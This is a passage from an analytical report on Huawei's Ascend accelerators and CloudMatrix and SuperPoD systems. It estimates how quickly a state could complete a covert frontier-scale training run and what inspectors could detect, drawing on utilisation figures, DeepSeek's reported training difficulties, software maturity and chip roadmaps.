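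Huawei's system also uses far more electricity. By the table's figures, it draws 3.9 times the power of the Nvidia rack and 2.3 times as much per unit of 16-bit throughput, while SemiAnalysis's own article gives 4.1 and 2.5 times. The gap per unit of throughput roughly doubles if Nvidia's chips use FP8. SemiAnalysis argues that this hardly matters in China, which has plenty of power and is short of chips. It might matter to an inspector, though, because large power demand is harder to hide. Twenty-six systems would draw about 14.5 MW, compared with about 6.3 MW for GB200 racks with the same 16-bit throughput.

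### Training results

The most detailed public training result on CloudMatrix 384 comes from a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how the team took DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, and trained it further on 910Cs. The aim was to improve the model's skill at operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and transport. Tom's Hardware, citing the Shenzhen government through the *South China Morning Post*, reports that the cluster had at least 1,000 chips and that Huawei took part.

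With the publicly available software setup, utilisation was 11.67%. The team raised it to 34.22% by changing how it divided the model among the chips, coordinating the ordinary processors better with the accelerators, and rewriting the slowest operations. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 10,000 910Cs, this would cut the time from 1,271 days to 434. Because software alone can make such a large difference, software skill is one of the biggest uncertainties in estimating how long a covert run would take.

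The team's profile of a training step shows where the time went. Communication took up 52.2% of the time the chips spent on all operations:

| Type of communication | Share of total time |
|---|---|
| Combining results within layers and across copies of the model | 25.2% |
| Passing results between pipeline stages | 19.2% |
| Sending tokens to experts and back | 7.6% |

Exchanges between experts, a central difficulty for Pangu Ultra MoE, were a small part of the total, which *SLAI T-Rex* attributes to the fast network. Other delays remained, and the chips were also slow at some of the arithmetic. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses sparse attention, in which each token is compared with only a selection of earlier ones. Collecting that scattered data took so long that the units processing it were calculating for less than a tenth of the time. These operations accounted for about a quarter of the time not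 spent on communication. Ordinary matrix multiplication kept the chip's matrix units more than 90% busy.

Even a fast network takes processing capacity away from training. Hu and colleagues found that a die had to use half of its 48 vector cores to reach 95% of the network's peak speed. When they trained a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 512 dies, Huawei's standard communication software slowed the calculations running alongside it by 25%. A version that avoided unnecessary copying reduced the slowdown to 13%. The researchers' own software made training steps up to 1.4 times as fast, partly by handing transfers to a separate part of the chip.

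Huawei or its staff took part in all the projects that produced these results. Further training of a finished model involves the same kind of arithmetic as training from scratch, so the 34% is useful evidence of speed. It is weaker evidence of whether 10,000 or more chips could work together for months, and none of the results settles whether the system can sustain a frontier run.

### How far size makes up for weaker chips

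Huawei's earlier mixture-of-experts run gives a rough idea of how much the larger network helps. Huawei reported 30.0% utilisation for Pangu Ultra MoE on 910Bs in ordinary eight-chip servers, only about four percentage points below the DeepSeek-V4-Pro result on CloudMatrix. The two models differ a great deal, and the network's true benefit could be larger because Huawei designed Pangu around Ascend chips, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Pro's sparse attention suits them badly. Still, there is no public evidence so far that CloudMatrix has greatly improved utilisation.

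The benefit also ends at 384 chips. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs many systems, since one CloudMatrix 384 at 34% utilisation would take about 31 years. Each chip can send only 50 GB/s between systems, about an eighth of its speed within one. Nvidia's racks have a similar drop, which Epoch AI puts at a factor of nine for the newer GB300. A developer with 10,000 910Cs would have to join 26 systems over this slower network. Matching their total computing speed would take 43 GB200 racks at 16 bits but only 22 in FP8, so Huawei's larger systems do not clearly reduce the number of units a big run has to connect over slower links.

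Epoch AI notes that Huawei does not publish key network measures for its large systems, such as bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of a system can send data to the other half. The missing figures matter less for CloudMatrix 384, because its network is non-blocking and researchers have measured speeds between individual dies. They matter more for the 8,192-chip successor, where Epoch AI expects distant chips to share congested links. Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best with Nvidia on large systems, but finds too little evidence from real workloads to assume that these systems make up for its weaker chips.

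CloudMatrix would help a covert run mainly by making large numbers of slow chips easier to use together. It does not reduce the number of chips a state must obtain. One system counts as about 303 H100e, but around 150 H100s training in FP8 could match its peak.

Xu said in September 2025 that Huawei had deployed more than 300 of these systems to over 20 customers. No later count appears to be public. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei has enough memory to make about 430,000 more 910Cs in 2026, which would fill about 1,100 systems if none were used elsewhere. The 300 systems from 2025 alone contain about 115,000 chips. If a state could bring all of those chips together and keep utilisation at 34%, they would complete 10²⁶ FLOP in about 38 days.

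## DeepSeek's abandoned training run and the state of Huawei's software

The Ascend training projects described so far all had Huawei's help, and all produced a working system. In 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which had built its earlier models on Nvidia chips, reportedly tried to train a model on Ascend chips and gave up. If the reports are right, a developer can lose months before a training run works, and the formula for training time does not include those months.

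### The R2 attempt

The Financial Times reported on 14 August 2025 that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's after it released its R1 model that January, and that DeepSeek then ran into persistent technical problems while training the successor, R2. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, the team could not complete a successful training run even with Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek returned to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference. *DeepSeek delays new AI model amid Huawei chip issues* (2025) gives these problems as the main reason R2 missed its planned May launch.

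The newspaper relied on three unnamed people. Other outlets repeated the story, including insideHPC (*DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs*, 2025) and Semafor (*DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure*, 2025). Epoch AI later described the failed attempt as fact. These repetitions add no independent evidence. No public account appears to give the type or number of chips, the length of the attempt or the specific faults, so an analyst cannot tell whether the run failed after an hour or a month.

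In June 2025, TechNode (2025) relayed a report by The Information that instead attributed the delay to a shortage of Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was also reportedly dissatisfied with R2's performance. Both accounts of the delay could be true, since a shortage of Nvidia chips would have given DeepSeek a reason to try Ascend, and a disappointing model would have delayed the launch on any hardware. R2's lateness is therefore a poor measure of how much time DeepSeek lost on the Ascend attempt.

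DeepSeek's public statements are less direct. A week after the Financial Times story, it released its V3.1 model and said the model's number format suited "soon-to-be-released next-generation domestic chips", according to Fortune (2025). Tech Buzz China notes that DeepSeek trains in FP8, which the Ascend 910C does not support. To train on that chip, DeepSeek would have had to rework its method for 16-bit arithmetic. This may explain part of the trouble with R2, but there is no direct evidence for it.

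### What the software has to do

Developers usually write a model in a general framework such as PyTorch. Huawei's CANN software, first released in 2018, translates that code into instructions for Ascend chips. Weaknesses in different parts of the software cause different kinds of delays.

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on the chip, such as multiplying two matrices. A slow kernel lowers utilisation at every step of the run. *SLAI T-Rex*, from a team in Shenzhen, profiled DeepSeek's V4-Pro on 910Cs and found that one kernel for sparse attention took 17% of the time the chips spent calculating, compared with 13% for the main matrix-multiplication kernel.

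A kernel that produces wrong results can do more damage, because the run may continue. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) describes such a case in Nvidia's own inference software. One kernel assumed that a model's layers were 4,096 numbers wide, but V4-Pro's are 7,168 wide. A check in the code caught the mismatch, and Nvidia's engineers removed the check without fixing the kernel. For more than a week, the software with its default settings produced invalid text without crashing. In training, an error of this kind would corrupt the model itself, and the developer would have to discard everything the model had learned since the error began.

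The compiler combines operations so that the chip doesn't have to fetch intermediate results from memory each time. Where it fails to do so, the chip runs a long series of tiny tasks. The Shenzhen team counted 206,503 kernel launches in the profile of a single training step. More than 40,000 only converted numbers between formats, and these took 6% of the calculating time. The chips' vector units accounted for over a third of that time but did arithmetic for only about 15% of it, and mostly moved data for the rest. The team had to merge many of these operations by hand.

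Communication libraries pass results between chips. If the library is slow, chips sit waiting, which again lowers utilisation. A bug in it can leave thousands of chips waiting for a message that never arrives, and the run stops until someone finds the cause.

Recovery software saves copies of the model and restarts training after a fault. Each fault costs the restart time plus, on average, half the interval between saved copies:

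share of time lost = (restart time + half the saving interval) ÷ time between faults

Suppose a fault stops a cluster every five and a half hours and the developer saves a copy of the model every hour. If a restart takes half an hour, the cluster loses 18% of its time, and a 100-day run takes 122 days. If a restart takes two hours, the cluster loses 45% of its time, and the run takes 183 days. Developers often measure utilisation over a stretch of smooth running, so a good published figure can include none of this loss.

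Tech Buzz China roughly estimates the combined effect of these losses. In its model, Nvidia's GB300 has about five times the raw computing speed of the 950DT, the version of the Ascend 950 meant for training, but delivers eight to ten times as much training. In this model, Ascend's lower utilisation and more frequent interruptions make the gap 1.6 to 2 times as wide as the specifications imply. The estimate depends on assumptions about failures, because nobody has published a side-by-side test of long training runs.

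### DeepSeek V4: inference, and some training

DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 models, V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash, on 24 April 2026. Within hours, Huawei engineers explained in a livestream how they had adapted CANN and the Ascend 950 to V4, as Chow and Chen reported in the South China Morning Post.

Huawei's inference software has improved greatly since R2. Shan and colleagues found that V4 worked on its release day with only Nvidia's and Huawei's software, whereas only Nvidia's had been ready when DeepSeek released V3 and R1. Part of DeepSeek's online service has run V4 on Huawei chips from the first day. Software from the US chipmaker AMD was barely usable at first, but AMD's engineers made V4-Pro more than 100 times as fast on one of their chips within 26 days, mainly by replacing slow substitutes with proper kernels. A skilled team can evidently repair very poor inference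 software quickly.

Accounts of V4's training conflict:

- According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*, Huawei said its chips had done some of V4's training.
- The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, also citing Reuters, narrows this to part of the training of V4-Flash. It adds that DeepSeek did not specify whether it had used Nvidia chips as well.
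- Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Ascend chips to train the new model, with no mention of "part".
- DeepSeek's technical report makes a smaller claim, as described in the Hangzhou government's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026). The company had verified its method of spreading a model's experts across chips on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware.

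Tech Buzz China points out that Huawei never specified the stage of training. The stage matters because pre-training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, needs far more computation than the later stages, known as post-training. Much of post-training consists of generating answers with the model and scoring them, which is close to inference. In a leaked transcript of an investor meeting, Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators. Tech Buzz China calculates that these could handle DeepSeek's inference and much of its post-training, and concludes that the evidence does not establish that DeepSeek used Huawei hardware for pre-training. V4 is therefore good evidence that Ascend can run a leading Chinese model, but weak evidence about whether it can train one from scratch.

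DeepSeek may try again to train a model on Huawei chips. In November 2026, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relayed a Chinese newspaper report, based on unnamed industry sources, that the company would train its next model on Ascend. The training will reportedly use the Ascend 950 and take place in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). If the plan holds, DeepSeek's first full training run on Huawei chips will come about two years after the R2 attempt. Software is not the only reason for the delay, since DeepSeek also had Nvidia chips to fall back on and Huawei did not plan to ship the 950DT until late 2026.

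### LongCat-2.0

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a large model entirely on Chinese accelerators, which DeepSeek reportedly could not do. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* describes a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which about 48 billion are active for each token. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* reports that the cluster had more than 50,000 chips and that the training data exceeded 35 trillion tokens. The table compares this run with Huawei's two.

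| Model | Parameters (active) | Chips | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra (2025) | 135 billion (all) | 8,192 Ascend 910B | Huawei |
| Pangu Ultra MoE (2025) | 718 billion (39 billion) | About 6,000 Ascend 910B | Huawei |
| LongCat-2.0 (2026) | 1.6 trillion (48 billion) | Over 50,000, type not disclosed | Meituan |

All three claims rest on the developer's word. Meituan has not named the chip either. Tech Buzz China inferred a 910B or similar chip, because Meituan said its accelerators had less memory than the 80 GB of Nvidia's H800, while a 910C has 128 GB. But *SLAI T-Rex* counts each of the 910C's 64 GB dies as a separate processor, and Meituan may have done the same, so its statement could also fit a 910C. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* reports that outside observers had inferred a 910C, partly from the same 64 GB figure, and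 that neither company had confirmed it.

A 910B and one die of a 910C are about equally fast, so the uncertainty hardly affects the training time, but it does affect the number of chips. If Meituan counted dies, its 50,000 accelerators were only 25,000 packaged 910Cs, and an inspector who compared the claim with sales or shipments would be off by a factor of two.

LongCat-2.0 took about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the six-FLOP rule. At 400 TFLOP/s per accelerator and 30% utilisation, 50,000 accelerators could do that in 19 days without interruptions. Tech Buzz China assumes that the cluster made progress 40% to 75% of the time, which would make the run 26 to 49 days long. Its own central estimate is 33 days. This cluster would need roughly 260 to 480 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP on the same assumptions. Meituan has not disclosed the run's length, the cluster's utilisation or how often chips failed.

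Meituan describes some of the work behind the run. It divided the training across the chips in six ways and says the layout of its network raised throughput by about 30%. It also made calculations repeatable, so engineers could tell a faulty result from normal variation, and added checks for random memory errors. Meituan says it never had to return to an earlier saved copy to undo a fault in the model. Tech Buzz China judged the account feasible and consistent but could not verify it.

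If the account is true, the R2 failure reflects the state of one team's software in 2025, not a fixed limit of Chinese chips. Independent testers can measure LongCat-2.0's quality, which gives analysts another partial check on the account. Tech Buzz China reports that third-party benchmarks show the model to be competent but below the leading models, which is consistent with a completed run of about this size.

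### How far behind is CANN?

Huawei began publishing CANN's source code in August 2025 to attract developers. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its own software libraries (Shan and Patel, 2026, *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*). These include kernels for matrix multiplication and attention, and a library for sending tokens between experts. DeepSeek also added Ascend support to TileLang, a programming language for writing kernels. Shan and Patel call Huawei's software ecosystem "already mature" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028, or even 2027.

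Epoch AI disagrees. It considers CANN years behind CUDA and observes that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them. Feng (2026) likewise reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded in inference but were struggling with training. In April 2026, TrendForce relayed an analysis that DeepSeek might get both training and inference working on Ascend within one to two years. It would still have to stabilise the compilers, kernels, communication libraries and training software.

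Shan and Patel disagree with Epoch AI partly because they looked at different tasks. Shan and Patel tested single chips and examined how DeepSeek's models run on them, while Epoch AI also compared training. Running a model does not test whether thousands of chips can work together for weeks, as large training runs require. Epoch AI's view fits the evidence on training better, although LongCat-2.0 counts against it.

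Epoch AI also makes a good argument that the gap will shrink. Nvidia's software improved partly because leading AI companies used it intensively enough to expose its faults. Chinese laboratories have a strong reason to get more out of each chip because they are short of them, and export controls push more of their work onto Ascend. Many also publish their models, and may be more willing than Western companies to share details of their designs with Huawei. Each large project then improves CANN for the next. Epoch AI thinks this process has only just begun.

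The Shenzhen project supports the argument. Feng's report of the team's post-training work appeared six weeks after DeepSeek released V4, and by July the team had nearly tripled its utilisation. The public setup had still needed a lot of work, since anyone using it unmodified would have reached only about a third of the team's final utilisation.

A covert run needs only adequate utilisation from CANN, regardless of how good CUDA is. The Shenzhen team's 34% is within the 30–50% range that Epoch AI considers typical of large runs, and a run at 34% would take only 17% longer than one at 40%. Faults could easily add more time than that, and there is far less evidence about how much they would add.

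### Lost utilisation or lost months

Immature software thus lowers utilisation throughout a training run and also delays its start. Which effect matters more depends on the size of the cluster. The table applies the Shenzhen team's two utilisation figures to an uninterrupted run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Ascend 910Cs | Days at 11.67% | Days at 34.22% | Days saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,271 | 434 | 837 |
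| 50,000 | 254 | 87 | 167 |

If a team needed six months to achieve this improvement, it would shorten a run on 10,000 chips by several times that long, but a run on 50,000 chips by slightly less than six months. Poor utilisation therefore delays a state with few chips the most. If a state has many chips, the preparation could take longer than the run.

Poor utilisation and software preparation also differ in how easily inspectors can detect them. Poor utilisation keeps a large cluster running for longer, which gives inspectors more time to notice its power demand and equipment. Most software preparation needs only a small number of chips and looks the same as legal work, so inspectors would find little evidence of it even if it took months. Faults that appear only when thousands of chips work together are an exception, because engineers have to look for them on the full cluster. It would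 help to know at what scale the R2 attempt failed, but that detail is not public.

Preparation might take weeks or years. The Shenzhen team had V4-Pro training within six weeks of the model's release, but it was adapting a finished model, with Huawei's involvement. About two years separate DeepSeek's first attempt from its planned V5 run. A secret project could be slower than either. DeepSeek failed even though it had Huawei's engineers in its offices and could discuss its problems with other companies. A government could order Huawei to help a secret project, but each engineer it brought in would be one more person who might reveal it, and the project could not openly ask anyone else about an unfamiliar fault.

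On the other hand, such a project could use everything that others have published, which now includes CANN's source code, DeepSeek's libraries and, according to TrendForce, Huawei's sample training code for adapting V4. Copying a design already proven on Ascend would avoid many of the problems of a new one. AI may also replace some of the missing engineers. The Shenzhen team built an AI agent that rewrites slow Ascend kernels, tests each new version on the chip and keeps those that are correct and faster. The team notes that such agents have much less Ascend code than CUDA code to learn from.

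The set-up delay is therefore the less dependable of the two for inspectors. It shrinks each time a Chinese company solves a problem openly, and a state could do much of the set-up work before breaking any rule. An agreement might slow this progress if it stopped Chinese companies from training above the threshold. They would then no longer discover and fix the faults that appear only in the largest runs, and a covert project would have to deal with those alone.

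## Ascend 950 and the chips Huawei plans after it

The Ascend 950, launched in 2026, is Huawei's first accelerator that can train in FP8. It is slower than the older 910C in 16-bit arithmetic, so it shortens a training run only if the developer can do most of the work at lower precision.

### One compute design, two kinds of memory

Each Ascend 950 contains two compute dies and two input/output dies. Huawei sells it as two separate chips, the 950PR and the 950DT, which use different kinds of memory. Xu presented the PR as a chip for recommendation systems and for prefill, the stage of inference when a model reads the user's prompt. The DT is for training and for decode, the stage when the model writes its answer one token at a time. Lockwood lists these figures from a Huawei white paper for the fastest version of each chip.

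| | 950PR | 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Active AI cores | 32 | 36 |
| Peak at 16 bits (TFLOP/s) | 486 | 547 |
| Peak in FP8 (TFLOP/s) | 919 | 1,034 |
| Peak in FP4 (TFLOP/s) | 1,784 | 2,007 |
| Memory | 128 GB | 144 GB |
| Memory speed | 1.6 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |

In prefill, the chip processes all the tokens of a prompt together, so it uses each number it fetches from memory many times. In decode, it has to fetch the model's weights again for every new token, so memory speed limits how fast it runs. Training falls between the two. Its large matrix multiplications reuse data as prefill does, but other steps, such as sparse attention, do little arithmetic on each byte.

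Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory is close to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower type found in phones. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory modules sit too far from the compute dies to be HBM. Chinese firms could supply LPDDR in quantity in early 2026, when HBM was scarce, so Huawei kept its HBM for the 950DT.

Huawei intends only the DT for training, but the PR could probably train models too. GitCode's *Matmul usage*, a page of developer documentation, lists the same formats for matrix multiplication on both chips. To run at full speed in FP8, the PR must perform about 570 operations on each byte it reads, compared with 260 for the DT and 590 for the H100. Memory bandwidth therefore limits the PR no more than it limits the H100, a standard training chip.

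How Huawei packages the PR may matter more. It sells a slower version as a plug-in card, and at most four of these cards can connect directly to each other, at about a sixth of the DT's full link speed. PRs in Huawei's cluster servers would suit training better, though the DT should still achieve higher utilisation. No training result on the PR appears to be public. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to make more than twice as many PRs as DTs in 2026, so an inspector who counted only DTs would miss most of the Ascend 950s.

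Many DTs are slower than the table shows. In Huawei's specifications for its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a cluster system, 64 chips have a combined FP8 peak of 58.8 PFLOP/s, or 919 TFLOP/s each, which matches a version with 32 active cores. The chips in Huawei's eight-chip server work out to 804 TFLOP/s each, which matches a 28-core version. Both products have 96 GB of memory per chip instead of 144 GB. The calculations below use the top version, which gives the shortest training time.

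### Slower than the 910C at 16 bits

The 950DT performs 547 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, 70% of the 910C's 780, mainly because Huawei put less silicon into the package. According to Epoch AI, the 910C has two compute dies of about 665 mm² each, and the 950 has two of about 400 mm². Huawei probably chose smaller dies because it now depends more on SMIC, whose process produces too many defects for large dies.

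Each core is about as fast as before at 16 bits. A 910C with 50 active cores reaches about 15.6 TFLOP/s per core, and the 950DT reaches 15.2. Unlike the 910C's cores, the 950's can also work in FP8 at twice the 16-bit speed and in FP4 at four times the 16-bit speed.

The published figures don't quite double from one format to the next because Huawei includes the vector units, which contribute about 60 TFLOP/s in every format. The matrix units alone reach about 487 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, 974 in FP8 and 1,947 in FP4.

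Which chip trains faster therefore depends on how much of the run can use FP8:

| Share of arithmetic in FP8 | Speed of a 950DT relative to a 910C |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| 63% | 1.00 |
| 85% | 1.17 |
| All | 1.33 |

(The table assumes that both chips achieve the same utilisation and that the 910C works in 16 bits throughout.)

The H100-equivalent (H100e) measure ranks the 910C above the 950DT. The 950DT's total processing performance (TPP) is 547 × 16, or about 8,750, which makes it 0.55 H100e. The 910C has a TPP of 12,480, or 0.79 H100e. An agreement that limited the combined TPP of a state's chips would therefore let it keep more 950DTs than 910Cs, even though each 950DT can finish an FP8 run sooner.

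Other changes could raise utilisation. Earlier Ascend chips fetched data from memory in blocks of at least 512 bytes, even when they needed only a few. The 950 can fetch 128 bytes at a time, which should help with the scattered reads that slowed DeepSeek's sparse attention on the 910C. The new cores also support SIMT, a way of running many small threads in parallel that Epoch AI describes as the model CUDA is built on, so developers should find it easier to adapt software written for Nvidia chips. Nobody appears to have published a training run on the 950, so how much these changes help is unknown.

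### The gap to Nvidia at each precision

The table compares the 950DT with four generations of Nvidia chips. The figures in brackets are multiples of the 950DT's speed in the same format.

| Peak (TFLOP/s) | 16-bit | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | 547 | 1,034 | 2,007 |
| H100 (2022) | 989.5 (1.8×) | 1,979 (1.9×) | no FP4 |
| B200 (2024) | 2,500 (4.6×) | 5,000 (4.8×) | 10,000 (5.0×) |
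| B300 | about 2,250 (4.1×) | about 4,500 (4.4×) | 13,500 (6.7×) |
| Rubin (2026) | – | – | 35,000 (17.4×) |

(The B200's FP4 speed and the B300's 16-bit speed assume the same ratios between formats as on Nvidia's GB200 systems.)

Epoch AI's estimate that the B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the Ascend 950 is for FP4, and comes from dividing 13,500 TFLOP/s by a rounded 2,000. Most chips are twice as fast in FP4 as in FP8, but the B300 is three times as fast. In FP8, the B300 is about 4.4 times as fast as the 950DT and no faster than the older B200. The 4.4 figure is better for comparing the chips for training today, because FP8 is the lowest precision with a solid record in large training runs.

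Epoch AI gives only the FP4 speed for Rubin. If Rubin's FP8 speed is a third to a half of that, as on the B300 and B200, the FP8 gap will be 11 to 17 times.

The gap in memory speed is smaller. The B300 reads its memory twice as fast as the 950DT, and Rubin 5.5 times as fast.

### HiFloat8

The Ascend 950 supports both standard layouts of FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. Each layout uses one bit for the sign and divides the other seven between the exponent, which sets the range of sizes the format can cover, and the fraction, which sets how finely it can distinguish values of similar size. E4M3 has four exponent bits and three fraction bits, while E5M2 has five and two. Developers often use E4M3 for a model's weights and results, and E5M2 for the corrections computed in training, which vary more in size.

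It also supports HiFloat8, Huawei's own format, which varies the number of fraction bits with the size of the number. Numbers between 1/8 and 16 get three fraction bits. Larger or smaller ones get two, and extreme ones get one or none. The idea is that most values in a model lie near the middle of the range and need the precision, while rare extreme values only need to avoid overflowing or becoming zero.

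| Format | Largest number of fraction bits | Range covered, in powers of two |
|---|---|---|
| FP8, E4M3 | 3 | 18 |
| FP8, E5M2 | 2 | 32 |
| HiFloat8 | 3 | 38 |
| FP16 | 10 | 40 |

A developer can therefore use one format for the whole calculation, with less need to rescale numbers to fit. HiFloat8's range is close to FP16's, but it is much less precise, although Xu claimed that it offers precision close to FP16 at the speed of FP8. Just above 1, HiFloat8 values are 1/8 apart and FP16 values are 1/1,024 apart. A model trained in HiFloat8 could still be nearly as good as one trained in FP16, because training tolerates a lot of rounding.

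Huawei first tested training in HiFloat8 by simulating its rounding on chips that did not support the format. Such tests can show whether a model learns properly, but they can't measure speed. The choice between HiFloat8 and FP8 makes little difference to estimates of training time, since the 950 runs both at the same rate. HiFloat8 would matter if it let developers do more of a run in 8 bits instead of 16.

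### Four-bit formats

Like Nvidia's NVFP4, Huawei's 4-bit formats store numbers in blocks that share a scale factor, but the block sizes and scale factors differ.

| Format | Values in a block | Scale factor | Average bits per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP4 (Ascend 950) | 32 | A power of two | 4.25 |
| NVFP4 (Nvidia) | 16 | Can be fractional | 4.5 |
| HiFloat4 (Ascend 960) | 64 | One for the block, plus adjustments for groups of eight and four | 4.5 |

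Suppose the largest number in a block is 10. In both MXFP4 and NVFP4, the two largest values before scaling are 6 and 4. NVFP4 can use a scale factor of 1.625 and store the number as 9.75. MXFP4 has to use a power of two, and with a factor of 2 the nearest values are 8 and 12, an error of 20% either way.

These errors make training less efficient. In Nvidia's NVFP4 report, an 8-billion-parameter model trained in MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match one trained in NVFP4. Nvidia had an interest in that result, but it is a reason to doubt that the 950's FP4 speed would shorten training much. Keeping some layers in BF16 already limits the speedup over FP8 to about 1.4 times, and training on 36% more tokens would cancel almost all of that gain.

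HiFloat4 may do better, but the 950 doesn't support it. Xu said HiFloat4 would be more precise than other 4-bit formats and described the benefit as faster inference. Huawei's researchers have also tried training models of modest size with it.

4-bit training has worked at moderate scale, as with Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter model, but no public 4-bit run appears to come close to 10²⁶ FLOP on any chip. A company could have done one that large without publishing it. Still, a state that relied on 4-bit training for a secret run would take a considerable risk to save at most about 30% of the time.

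### The 950DT reaches customers

Huawei began selling Ascend 950PR cards on 20 March 2026, within the quarter it had promised. The 950DT followed in the autumn. In September, Huawei's *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026) described the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which uses 950DTs, as already in "large-scale commercial use". TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reported that Huawei's cloud service on Ascend 950 clusters would open on 30 September in China and on 30 November for customers abroad.

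The latest evidence, from 20 November, is ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). Citing the South China Morning Post, it reported that the first cluster built on the 950DT had started work the week before. That fits badly with large-scale use in September. But the headline calls it the first "export" cluster, and the cluster's site serves foreign customers, so it may be only the first 950DT cluster for export.

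The cluster cost 1 billion yuan, or about $150 million. Epoch AI assumes the DT costs $20,000 per chip, so that sum would buy at most 7,500 chips, with nothing left for buildings or networking.

The 950DT has shipped, but public reports mostly concern its use for inference. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*, DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models. Such a cluster could also train them.

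### The Atlas 950 SuperPoD

Huawei still compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Xu announced the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which connects up to 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips, 21 times as many chips as a CloudMatrix 384. The full version has 128 cabinets of chips and 32 of network equipment, and occupies 1,000 m². Its peak FP8 performance is about 8 EFLOP/s. At 34% utilisation, one such system would complete 10²⁶ FLOP in about 400 days, compared with 31 years for a CloudMatrix 384.

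The system Huawei currently lists on its product page is much smaller, with a maximum of 1,024 chips. The machine Huawei displayed in July 2026 had the same number, according to *华为全联接大会* (董, 2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site.

The network design may explain why. According to Epoch AI, Huawei connects 64 chips in each cabinet and 16 cabinets in each group of 1,024 chips, then joins eight groups through another layer of switches. Chips in different groups share the links in that layer, where congestion is most likely. The product on the page is a single group, which does not need that layer, so its success would not show that the full system works.

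Each chip in the listed product can send about 840 GB/s into the network, roughly twice as much as a 910C and close to the 900 GB/s of Nvidia's Blackwell. Nvidia's 72-chip rack is non-blocking, meaning all its chips can communicate at full speed at once, but Huawei's figure covers only how fast each chip can send data into the network.

Large mixture-of-experts models could suit this design. Epoch AI notes that much of the traffic between experts consists of very small messages, so link bandwidth matters less than how quickly a chip can send and receive them. The developer still has to keep most of the traffic between nearby chips.

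Xu said the full SuperPoD would train models 17 times as fast as the 384-chip system. It would have 21 times as many chips, so each 950DT would train only about 80% as fast as a 910C. That is closer to the 70% ratio of their 16-bit speeds than to the 133% that training in FP8 should allow. Xu did not name the model or the number format, and he spoke a year before the system was due. Either the estimate assumed mostly 16-bit training, or Huawei expected large losses in the network.

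Huawei also claims that, in a simulated cluster of 100,000 chips, utilisation was 2.75 times as high with systems of about 4,000 chips as with eight-chip servers. The company says communication takes more than 40% of training time on ordinary servers, but eliminating a 40% loss would make training only 1.67 times as fast. For a gain of 2.75 times, at least 64% of the time must have been avoidable waiting. Utilisation in the simulated eight-chip servers was therefore probably far below what Huawei's engineers achieved with such servers when training Pangu Ultra MoE, although that cluster had only 6,000 chips.

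The SuperPoD saves little electricity compared with CloudMatrix 384. A cabinet of 64 950DTs draws about 100 kW, or 1.6 kW per chip, compared with 1.5 kW per chip for the older system. Per kilowatt, the cabinet's FP8 peak is only about 10% higher than CloudMatrix's 16-bit peak, and counting the SuperPoD's network cabinets would reduce that gain. A site with 10,000 950DTs would need about 16 MW, so switching from the 910C to the 950DT would not make a site harder to detect from its power demand.

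The SuperPoD's size also gives Huawei less of an advantage over Nvidia than one would expect from the chip counts. Seven of Nvidia's 72-chip Rubin racks have higher peak FP4 performance than the full 160-cabinet SuperPoD.

### The roadmap to 2029

At its September 2026 conference, Huawei brought the next generation forward and extended its plans by a year.

| Chip | Date announced in 2025 | Date announced in 2026 | FP8 target (TFLOP/s) | FP4 target (TFLOP/s) |
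|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 960DT | Late 2027 | Early 2027 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Ascend 960PR | Late 2027 | Third quarter of 2027 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Ascend 970 | Late 2028 | 2028 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Ascend 980 | – | 2029 | Not published | Not published |

The performance targets come from the 2025 roadmap, which gave a single set of figures for the 960 series. In 2026, Huawei confirmed that the 960 would double the 950's performance and said computing power would keep doubling with the 970 and 980.

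If Huawei keeps to these figures, the 960DT will match the H100's FP8 speed in early 2027. The 970 will reach 80% of the B200's speed.

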